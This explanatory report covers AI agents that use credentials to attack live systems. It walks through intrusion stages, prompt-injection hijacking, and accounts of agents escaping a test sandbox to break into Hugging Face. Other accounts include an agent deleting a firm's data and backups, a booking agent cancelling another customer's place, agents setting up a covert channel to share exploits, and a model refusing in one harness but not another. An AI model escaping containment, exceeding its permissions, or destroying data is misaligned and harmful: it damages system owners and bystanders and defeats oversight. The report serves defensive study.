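# AI agents with credentials attacking production systems

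## What it means for an agent to hold credentials and attack a production system

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can issue commands to other software and act on the results. Companies give agents accounts on their networks to write code, answer customers or look after servers, and intruders use agents to break into networks. In both settings the agent usually depends on credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof of who is making a request and what they may do. A production system is a live system that an organisation or its customers depend on, as opposed to a test copy. An agent with a working credential and a network connection can steal from, alter or disable one. Documented cases vary in severity, from espionage campaigns to someone losing a place in a gym class.

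### How an agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it, often called a harness, turns some of that text into action. An operator sets a goal, such as keeping a server running, and the harness passes it to the model with a list of tools, which might include a command line or a database connection. The model writes a request to use one of them. The harness carries out the request and adds the output to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the model returns an answer or someone stops it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber agencies in five countries, also includes memory and planning software in its description of an agent, and notes that some agents can start other agents to handle parts of a task.

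The model receives everything as text, including the operator's instructions, web pages and error messages. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the failure to separate commands from content "instruction boundary collapse". This failure lets outsiders take over an agent they have no account on.

When an agent attacks a system, the system's logs typically show which account did what and when. The agent's operator may have a fuller record, including the reasoning the model wrote between commands, so the victim can often establish what happened well before anyone can establish why.

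### How credentials reach an agent

The simplest way for an agent to get credentials is for an operator to create an account or key for the task and give it to the agent. The six agencies warn against keys that never change or that several agents share, because intruders can steal them more easily. A shared key also makes it harder to work out later which agent did what.

Agents can also inherit credentials. A coding agent on a developer's laptop commonly runs with the developer's permissions and can read whatever the developer can read. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read the machine's stored variables instead, and leaked live passwords.

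Other credentials are left exposed. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and tokens in code that people published on the hosting site GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. It found 24,008 distinct credentials in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and 2,117 of the credentials were valid. More than 64% of the credentials that the company had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks, and its counts do not show how much access each credential gives. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, has recorded scanning since March 2026 for exposed files where agent software stores its credentials.

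The last route is theft from a machine that an intruder already controls. Shai-Hulud 2, a wave of malicious software packages, collected credentials from the machines it infected. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of those machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, nearly five per machine. Most of the machines were automated build servers.

### Identity, permission and normal use

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, treats authentication (checking an identity) separately from authorisation (deciding what that identity may do). A bank customer proves who she is by logging in, but the bank must still check whether she may move money out of a particular account each time she asks.

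Software often handles permissions badly. It may check them only once, at start-up, or grant an account far more than its job needs. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions its task requires. This is harder to apply to agents because, as Booth and colleagues point out, nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions an agent will need.

When an intruder presents a valid credential, the login shows no obvious sign of an attack. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017), a regularly updated entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that intruders who log in with real accounts may avoid using malicious software, and that some choose former employees' accounts because the owner is no longer there to notice. Defenders then have to look for odd behaviour, such as a login at a strange hour or logins from two distant countries within minutes.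 These signals probably work less well on agents' accounts, because a legitimate agent may work all night from a rented cloud machine and issue different commands each time. The six agencies warn that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity produce logs that appear legitimate, which delays detection.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how harm can also come from a combination of actions that are each authorised. For example, an office agent may have permission to read the customer list and to send email, although nobody meant it to email the list to a stranger.

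### The stages of an intrusion

Marlow Cycles is a hypothetical bicycle rental company. It has a booking website, a database of customers and payments, a build server that tests new code and installs it on the website, and nightly backups in cloud storage.

A developer at Marlow accidentally publishes code that contains an access token. Nobody revokes the token, and an intruder uses it to log in to the build server as the developer. The intruder now has a foothold, which is the first machine or account an intruder controls inside a target.

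The developer's account can run tests and little else. But any user of the build server can read the file that holds the key for installing code on the live website. Copying that key gives the intruder more permissions than the owner gave the account or process, which is called privilege escalation.

Marlow's engineers made one key for everything to save trouble, and the intruder now uses it to reach both the database and the backup storage. Using access to one system to reach others is called lateral movement, and at Marlow it requires no software flaw. Separate keys would have confined the damage to the website. Instead, the intruder can copy the customer records, change the prices or delete everything.

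Real intrusions are messier and often circle back to collect more credentials, but they still recognisably follow this order. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes an intrusion in which an agent used harvested credentials to move from one data-processing machine into several internal clusters of machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes much of that progress to service credentials, which software uses to log in to other software.

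An agent that works for Marlow might skip most of this. If its job is to install code on the website, it has the powerful key from the start.

### Theft, alteration and loss of service

The three kinds of harm an intruder could do to Marlow call for different repairs. Theft leaves the website running, so the company may not notice for months, and no backup can undo it. Marlow can reverse alterations if it can work out which records are false and has a clean copy to compare them with, but false records are hard to find when the changes are small and scattered. Marlow would notice a loss of service within minutes, and the damage would depend mostly on whether the backups survived.

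A single command can do more than one kind of harm. Deleting the database, for example, destroys records and stops bookings. index.vn's *AI assistant autonomously deletes a company's data within 9 seconds* reports that the founder of PocketOS, a small software company, said an agent did roughly this to his firm, deleting its data and backups in nine seconds.

### Four origins

The harm alone does not show how an attack came about. In a directed attack, a person chose the goal or the target and used agents to carry it out. MITRE lists two such attacks. In a breach of Mexican government systems, the intruder had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, log in to victims' machines with compromised credentials. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the intruder used harvested credentials to enter internal databases and other systems.

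An attack is unsanctioned if the agent's operator neither ordered nor wanted it. The Hugging Face intrusion is an example. OpenAI was running its agents through hacking exercises in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they could reach, when they got out and broke into Hugging Face.

In an accident during assigned work, the owner gives the agent access to a system to do a job, and the agent damages that system while doing it, as happened at PocketOS.

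Finally, an outsider can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means placing hostile text where the model will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reported work by the firm Tenet Security on tricking coding agents into running an attacker's code. The attacker needs no credential because the agent already has one. Security engineers call the agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions manipulates into using its permissions on their behalf.

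Every case except the accident involves an attacking agent, meaning one that breaks into, alters or disables a system without the owner's permission, whether or not a person told it to.

### Two borderline cases

In August 2026 an Australian technology professional asked his agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude through a platform called OpenClaw, to book him a gym class. According to the incident-response group AUSCERT (2026), the agent got around the booking limits and reserved places weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list where he was fourth. The agent removed the person at the top of the list and could not restore that person's place. In a message reproduced in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), it told the user that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations".

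Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the cancelled gym booking Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described it as specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of a goal by a route its user did not intend, and that sounds closer to an accident. Whether it was an attack depends on whose system the agent changed and whether the owner had allowed the change. The gym let customers manage their own bookings but had not agreed to let them cancel each other's, even though its software failed to prevent it. The episode was therefore an unsanctioned attack, though a very small one, and the harm was alteration. If the gym's own agent had removed the other customer while tidying the list, that would have been an accident. There is some doubt about "unsanctioned", because the man did ask about jumping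 the queue, and a user who asks for that without caring how it happens is close to directing an attack. According to the Directorate, he never explicitly approved the cancellation.

The six agencies describe a second, hypothetical case. An organisation gives an agent broad permissions so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record of who has been on the network.

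This case fits better as a hijacking than as a directed attack. A person chose the goal, but the agent belonged to the organisation under attack, and the employee had no authority to order the deletion. The label matters because it helps identify the missing control, since the system checked the agent's permissions but not those of the person asking. If the same employee had used his own agent and a stolen key, the attack would have been a directed one, and the organisation's first problem would have been the key.

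### When the other party is an agent

System owners also use defending agents, which detect, investigate or block attacks, or repair the damage. An intrusion can now run for some time between two agents with no person watching. Each side's agent also reads text that the other side produced. An attacker's commands end up in the logs that a defending agent examines, so the attacker can use them to pass it hostile text. A defender can also plant text for an attacking agent to find.

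Neither side can usually tell at first what it is dealing with. Speed is a poor guide to whether an intruder is using a language model, because scripts without one can also be fast. In *22 Seconds to Compromise*, Jiminez (2026) watched an intruder log in to a decoy server, install a back door and change the main password within 22 seconds, and concluded that a pre-written script had done it. *Hunting for AI Hackers* describes an attempt to tell language models from scripts using decoy servers that measured response times and contained planted instructions, which a language model might follow and a script would not.

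Hugging Face recognised that an agent system had attacked it but did not know which model was involved, or whose it was. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had published its account. Legitimate agents are hard to recognise too. NIST wants access systems to distinguish agents from people, but the project page for that work, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments. To an attacking agent, a refused connection looks much the same whether a person, a defending agent or a broken cable caused it.

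### Kinds of evidence

Controlled tests put agents into purpose-built networks, called cyber ranges, where researchers know every flaw in advance and can repeat each attack. These tests can show what an agent is able to do under stated conditions, but they give little idea of how often such attacks happen to real companies or how well a defended network would resist them.

Incident reports from the companies involved give the closest view of how a real attack worked at each stage. But these companies have reputations to protect and sometimes products to sell, and the SANS Internet Storm Center advised reading OpenAI's first disclosure as marketing until someone corroborated it. It helps to have reports from both the victim and the operator, because they hold different logs. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies found the same credentials in their separate investigations.

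Counts of incidents are weaker evidence. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-written summary. A rising total in such a monitor could reflect more attacks or more newspaper stories about them. Decoy servers record attackers directly, but mainly those looking for weakly protected machines. An intruder who logs in to a real company with a valid key, copies the data and leaves may not appear in any of these sources.

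## Arguments about what changes when the attacker is an agent

A person with the leaked token could have carried out every step of the Marlow Cycles intrusion by hand, and people have broken into companies in roughly this way for decades. Those who think agents make such attacks more dangerous say that agents work fast, do not tire, lose little when an attempt fails, and can run as many copies that share what they discover. If that is right, a defence that has held only because human intruders run out of time or patience may not hold against an agent.

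Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, argues that a human attacker has limited attention and must choose which leads to follow, while an agent can follow thousands. Lorica advises companies to look for protections that implicitly depend on an attacker's impatience, such as an internal address that is safe only because few people know about it.

### Persistence and cheap failure

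Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions in the Hugging Face intrusion, and Lorica notes that most of the attempts failed. The agents dropped approaches that didn't work, returned to earlier ones, and succeeded once they could combine enough ordinary weaknesses.

A simple probability model with invented numbers shows why persistence could matter so much. Suppose each attempt to get past a control succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 9.5% chance of getting in. Without getting any better at a single try, an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance.

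This result depends mostly on the assumption that the tries are independent. Suppose instead that the control has a 10% chance of containing a flaw. If the flaw exists, each try has a 1% chance of finding it; otherwise every try fails. The first try still has a 0.1% chance of working, but 3,000 tries now succeed only about 10% of the time, and further tries add almost nothing. A long random key that hasn't leaked is close to the flawless case, because even 3,000 guesses have almost no chance of finding it.

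Real attempts by agents probably fall between these two versions. Copies of the same model tend to produce similar ideas, so the thousandth attempt may largely repeat the tenth. But an agent can also read an error message and change its next attempt. Xu and colleagues point out that older attack software ran fixed procedures that people had to update by hand. Ordinary scanning programs don't tire either, but agents can also vary their work over a long run, which is new and takes more computing than a scan.

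An attacker can fail repeatedly without much risk only if nobody notices. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good, even an attacker with unlimited patience gets in only about 9% of the time. Defenders can raise the risk of each try by planting decoys. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends fake identities and credentials because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. But it also observes that the early probing showed up as low-confidence signals, each too minor to escalate. If nobody connects such signals, the attacker can go on failing at almost no risk.

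### Many copies and shared discoveries

Running agents in parallel may change which targets are worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers used to ignore niche or custom systems because breaking into each one took too much manual effort, and that agents remove much of that effort. Companies like Marlow benefited because they were too small to be worth attacking by hand.

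One objection is that breaking in does not by itself make money. Someone still has to sell the data or negotiate a ransom, and a bicycle rental company has little worth selling. This probably limits how many small firms criminals will attack, but it is less reassuring about unsanctioned attacks, where nobody is weighing the proceeds against the effort.

Copies can also share what they find. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers at the Black Hat security conference described agents that set up a covert communications channel, exchanged exploits and coordinated their attacks. Sharing is not new, since criminals already trade stolen passwords and tools. A group of agents can also spread a mistaken belief as easily as a correct one, and defenders can watch or cut off a shared channel. Lorica does not assume that every group of agents will cooperate like this, but it advises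 companies to treat communication between agents as a permission that the company controls.

Sharing matters most when one discovery defeats several defences. Suppose Marlow puts three controls in front of its customer records: a separate login, a network rule that blocks most machines, and an alarm that cuts off bulk copying. In this second invented model, each control fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

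A shared cause, such as an exposed administrator key that can change every setting, could also disable all three controls. If the chance of that is 5%, the chance of total failure becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times higher. A fourth independent control would reduce this only to about 5.0%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to 2.6%.

OpenAI itself may have had this kind of problem. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an incident in which agents gained administrator rights over important systems inside the company, including its central credential store. An exposed master key is just as useful to a human intruder. The argument about agents is only that one of many copies is more likely to find it, and the model can't be used to estimate how much more likely.

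### Speed

Lorica cites an intrusion that took less than ten hours with AI and would have taken people an estimated two weeks. In another case, Google watched an attacker go from one compromised cloud resource to a mass credential-harvesting campaign in under six hours.

The third model is a race. Counting from the moment the intruder gets a foothold, harm occurs if

time to impact < time to detect + time to respond.

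Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Marlow needs 6 hours to notice an intruder and another 24 to revoke the keys, because the owner has to approve it. Marlow would stop a two-week intrusion with more than twelve days to spare, but a ten-hour intrusion would finish 20 hours before the keys were revoked. Even instant detection would not be enough, because revoking the keys would still take 24 hours. If Marlow still took 6 hours to notice the intruder but could revoke the keys in 3, it would stop the intrusion an hour before it finished. Lorica recommends measuring the time from detection to containment and deciding in advance which steps can happen automatically.

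An agent speeds up the parts of an attack where a human intruder would stop to read the results and decide what to do next. Scripts were fast long before agents, as the 22-second takeover of a decoy server showed, but only at steps their authors had planned.

The three times affect one another, though the model treats them as separate. A hurried intruder makes more noise and so may be detected sooner. Defenders can also slow the attacker with separate keys and decoys. An intruder whom nobody detects succeeds at any speed, so stealth matters more than speed for quiet theft with a valid credential.

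### Whether AI favours attack or defence

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that agents make three things harder to predict at once: what an attack tool will do, how far its effects will reach and who will be able to use it. Earlier tools changed one of these at a time. Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits, let less skilled people carry out attacks, but its contents were known and its user still picked the target. Happe and colleagues think those limits compensated for the wider access, and that agents weaken them all at once. They expect attackers to gain in the short term, but say the same technology may eventually make good defence more widely available.

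According to AI companies' own accounts of misuse, attackers have mostly used language models to speed up existing work and rarely for novel attacks. So the lower skill requirement may so far have increased the number of capable attackers more than the variety of attacks.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related imbalance. One person can deploy an attacking agent with very little infrastructure, while a defending agent needs integration with existing systems, testing and coordination across an organisation. Much of this work comes from the need to keep the service running. An intruder loses very little if their agent crashes Marlow's booking site, but if Marlow's defending agent mistakes the payment server for an intruder and disconnects it, Marlow causes an outage while trying to prevent one.

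Defenders have advantages, though. They have the system's logs and often its source code, and they have the right to change the system. A defending agent can look for flaws in new code before anyone outside has seen it, and fixing a flaw once stops every attacker from using it. In the first model, the fix sets p to zero, so no number of attempts will succeed. Defenders can also attack their own systems, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that they will need agents to do this, because people cannot match the scale of automated attacks.

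An agent that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that defensive AI may shift the balance in unpredictable ways, and treats how to steer it towards safety as an open question. Contests between attacking and defending agents have tested parts of the argument, but they rarely involve paying customers who would be affected if the service went down.

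The balance between attacker and defender probably depends a good deal on who is defending. A large software company can read and repair its own code, and has staff watching overnight. Marlow rents most of its software, so it must wait for someone else to fix it, and it has nobody watching overnight. The case that attackers have the advantage is strongest for organisations like Marlow.

### Old moves at a new pace

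McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, argues in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* that agents do not call for a different kind of defence. McKerchar sees nothing new in the methods used against Hugging Face, where the agents exploited flaws, stole credentials and used them to move between systems. McKerchar therefore recommends familiar remedies: controlling credentials carefully, leaving fewer paths open to the internet, and blocking the techniques that exploits rely on instead of racing to patch each flaw. McKerchar also says the attack was conspicuous and was caught by detections already in place.

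Lorica agrees that the weaknesses were mostly ordinary but questions whether a company can go on handling them at its old pace. If revoking a credential takes three approvals and a meeting, Lorica writes, a company can understand an attack perfectly and still lose. At Hugging Face, the security systems raised warnings but escalation was too slow. McKerchar also wants companies to rehearse a response "that runs at speed".

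Both views fit the three models. Good credential control removes flaws and shared causes, which protects a company no matter how fast or persistent the attacker is. But no company removes all of them, and the race between attacker and defender matters for those that remain. The fundamentals still come first, but a company that practises them with human approval at every step is probably now too slow.

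McKerchar regards stealth as the bigger uncertainty. There is no public collection of stealthy techniques to train a model on, and training on coding tasks does not reward a model for going unnoticed, which is some reason to expect agents to stay noisy. But Sophos also found an attacker who used a dozen agents to test ways of evading security software and produced nearly 80 modules, covering more than 70 techniques, in days instead of weeks. People can evidently use agents to work on stealth even if the agents are not naturally good at it, so defenders should be careful about relying on noise to detect agents.

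### Deterrence when nobody chose the target

The threat of prison works by deterring a person who is deciding whether to attack. It can still deter someone who would direct an agent to attack, although agents may make that person harder to find. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, predicts that courts will treat a directed agent as a tool, so the user's intent will determine liability.

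In an unsanctioned attack, no person decided to attack, so punishment can only influence earlier choices about how far to loosen the model's safeguards, how to build the sandbox and how closely to watch it. Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro argues in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that an organisation is accountable for those choices even if the agent acted on its own. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher interviewed in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it shifts the blame from the people who ran the experiment to the model.

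Blame can also spread among several companies. Happe and colleagues point out that one company may make the model, another may build the attack software around it, and a third may run the combined system. Each can say that one of the others made the harmful decision.

Attribution also becomes harder, because tracing an attack to its operator no longer establishes that the operator wanted it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The company's explanation that a test had escaped might have been true, but a government that had ordered an attack could offer the same explanation, and the US government would have had little way to check it without the company's internal records.

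### Knowing access under US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. Its text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. The law counts corporations as persons, so prosecutors could in principle charge an AI company, but they would have to show that the company intended the access.

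The Justice Department's *9-48.000*, its charging policy for the Act, requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack days later. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. His comparison describes the seriousness of the conduct well, but it also adds a person who knew what was happening, which the actual case lacks.

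*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests a possible way around this, using a clause about recklessness. It suggests that a company which deliberately disables a capable model's safeguards, and leaves it some connection to the outside, may be recklessly disregarding a known risk. But the clause punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then "recklessly causes damage", so the access must still be intentional even though recklessness is enough for the damage. The Act also defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems, which does not obviously include copying files.

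Schneier asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across university, government and military computers in 1988. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of its creator, Robert Morris, even though the worm had spread without further direction from him. The main difference is that Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers and released it deliberately, though he did not intend the damage. OpenAI told its agents to attack targets inside a test, and it is disputed whether that amounts to intending access to someone else's computers.

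It is also unclear who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. On August 4, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about an agent, made by the AI company Perplexity, that shopped on Amazon for customers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that the customer had probably accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not, partly because all communication went through the customer's own machine. The ruling was preliminary, and the court left room for a different result if an agent were more autonomous or the connection more direct. The ruling offers OpenAI little protection, since no customer stood between its test agents and Hugging Face.

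Repeated incidents may make it harder for companies to plead ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argues that only the first company whose agent broke into a system could honestly say it did not know agents might do this. California says in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Courts also treat wilful blindness, in which a defendant deliberately avoids confirming the facts, as a form of knowledge. Still, knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that one is breaking into a particular system now, so Kajunju's argument seems to support a claim of recklessness better than one of knowing access.

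Federal officials have shown little sign of testing these theories. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel suggested focusing on people who create models to commit crimes. A June 2026 executive order directs prosecutors to give priority to AI-enabled hacking but creates no new offence.

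### Civil suits and a proposed crime

Civil claims can avoid the question of knowing access, though probably not under the same Act. It lets victims sue only if there has been a violation, and it bars claims for negligently designed software. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and misled the public about its testing. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable, and seeks an injunction and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out over a problem every major lab faces. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier civil suit that seeks a court order to prevent further attacks. OpenAI says that suit has no merit. California has also passed a law that generally stops civil defendants from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted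 autonomously.

This gives companies a reason to take precautions. Cohen and colleagues advise recording the risk assessment before reducing any safeguard, because the record can help rebut a charge of recklessness. But the record would also be evidence that the company had foreseen the danger, so it helps only if the precautions were reasonable.

British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause this kind of harm.

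In the US, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone knew about a particular intrusion. Bailey doubts that amending the Act to cover such hacks would necessarily help, because computer-crime laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology.

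## Controlled tests of agents attacking networks

Researchers can measure how far an agent gets into a network by giving it a target, a starting point and a budget. The simplest tests omit the defenders that most large companies have. Scores have risen so fast that most results from before the summer of 2026 are now out of date. Some older studies are still useful because they compared agents with people or ran the same model in several harnesses.

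### A live university network

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten of these professionals and a group of agents try to break into Stanford University's computer science network. The network has about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (separately addressed sections), seven of which are reachable from the internet. Staff and students were using it during the test, so it was a production system.

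Every participant, human or agent, started with a machine loaded with standard hacking tools and an account with a student's permissions. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers tested six existing agents and also built their own harness, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and assigns work to sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. A separate component checks whether reported weaknesses are real. The harness periodically summarises progress and clears the model's working text so that ARTEMIS can run for much longer.

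Each valid weakness earned points for how hard it was to find and exploit and how much harm it could do. The best professional scored 111.4. The stronger of two ARTEMIS versions came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine professionals.

That ranking depends partly on the formula, which gave extra credit for technical difficulty. ARTEMIS submitted 11 weaknesses, 9 of them valid, while two of the professionals found 13 valid ones each. One of those two finished behind ARTEMIS because of the extra credit. If the formula had counted only severity, that person would have come first and ARTEMIS would still have come second.

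The version that came second cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The version running only on OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $18 an hour, and it came seventh, beating five of the ten professionals.

ARTEMIS made some mistakes that a person would have caught at once. It reported that default passwords had worked on a server, when the server had sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it could not operate a graphical interface. The same limitation helped on an old server whose login page modern browsers refused to load. The professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

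The researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting one. With only ten people and one scored run for each version of ARTEMIS, the study was too small for statistical testing. A normal penetration test lasts one to two weeks, so the study's ten-hour limit may have favoured participants who worked quickly.

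### What the harness added

The researchers ran GPT-5 in five harnesses, the software that surrounds the model. It found weaknesses when running in only three of them, and comparing those three gives some idea of what the harness contributed.

| Harness | Model | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Five supervising models, with Claude Sonnet 4 for sub-agents | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 |
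| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | GPT-5 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, a research harness | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 |

GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. Changing the models inside ARTEMIS raised the score by another 79%. Lin and colleagues attribute this second increase to stronger models, but the higher-scoring version also combined several supervising models instead of using one, which may also have helped.

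Much of the harness's benefit probably came from keeping the model working for longer. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) reports that Codex stopped after 17 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS was still submitting weaknesses after eight and a half hours. ARTEMIS made little difference on Cybench, a set of short "capture the flag" exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. ARTEMIS kept the model working and organised across thousands of machines, but it does not seem to have made the model better at hacking a single one.

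The harness also affected whether a model would take part. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task in Claude Code but never refused in ARTEMIS. Jones, who works for the AI security company Gray Swan, says ARTEMIS's detailed security instructions were enough to get the model to take part, and that the team used no special tricks to get around the safeguards. A model that refuses a task in its developer's own product may therefore not refuse it in someone else's.

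A team at Carnegie Mellon University, working with Anthropic, built a copy of the network involved in the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax, using the layout and types of flaw that congressional investigators had documented. According to HSToday's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show How AI Can Autonomously Hack Enterprise Networks*, the language model planned the attack by choosing from a list of general actions, and sub-agents, some of which did not use a language model, issued the commands. The system exploited flaws, installed malicious software and copied data out without human guidance. HSToday gives no success rate, cost or human comparison, and quotes Brian Singer, who led the project, as saying that the system "only works under specific conditions".

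The Stanford study included Incalmo, the harness Singer's team developed. Incalmo found nothing because its fixed sequence of tasks got stuck during early scanning. Its success on the Equifax copy may therefore have depended on how well it suited that network.

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, object that a layer of ready-made actions hides agents' frequent failures in issuing exact commands and recovering from errors. They built an isolated Windows network without such a layer and started the agent with few permissions on one workstation. It had to complete a chain of nine or ten tasks, including obtaining an administrator's credentials, moving to another machine and reading a protected file. The researchers compared agents working freely, agents following plans they had written themselves, and agents following an expert's plan. Agents with the expert's plan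 completed the most tasks, so some of their success came from a person. Agents still failed often in all three conditions, and one recurring cause was mishandling credentials they had already obtained.

### From chatbots to agents

By April 2026, an ordinary coding agent could do a lot without a specialised harness. In an earlier study, the research organisation RAND gave participants, including novices and technical users, some with a background in security, eight hours to solve a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Using chatbots from August 2025 gave them no statistically significant advantage, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

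In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then tested Claude Code on the same challenges, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung.

No group of novices used the agents, so the claim in the title is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the instructions needed no expertise, but a beginner would still have to install the software and notice when the agent was stuck. The model and the harness both changed between the two rounds, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A person using a chatbot has to run each suggested command and paste back the result, and can make mistakes at either step. An agent does both itself, so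 the harness may account for much of the improvement.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on a break-in that a different model had begun, which saved it time and money. Suppose an intruder at Marlow Cycles creates a spare administrator account that the company misses when it revokes the leaked token. The next agent could skip most of the intrusion, and investigators would find it harder to tell the two intruders apart. In a test, the second model could look faster and cheaper than it is if researchers don't restore the target between runs.

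### The UK's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated company networks to test models on longer attacks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the intruder starts with initial access and must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the harness as a standard loop with hacking tools, in which a model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Because the harness was simple, the scores mostly reflect the model and its token budget.

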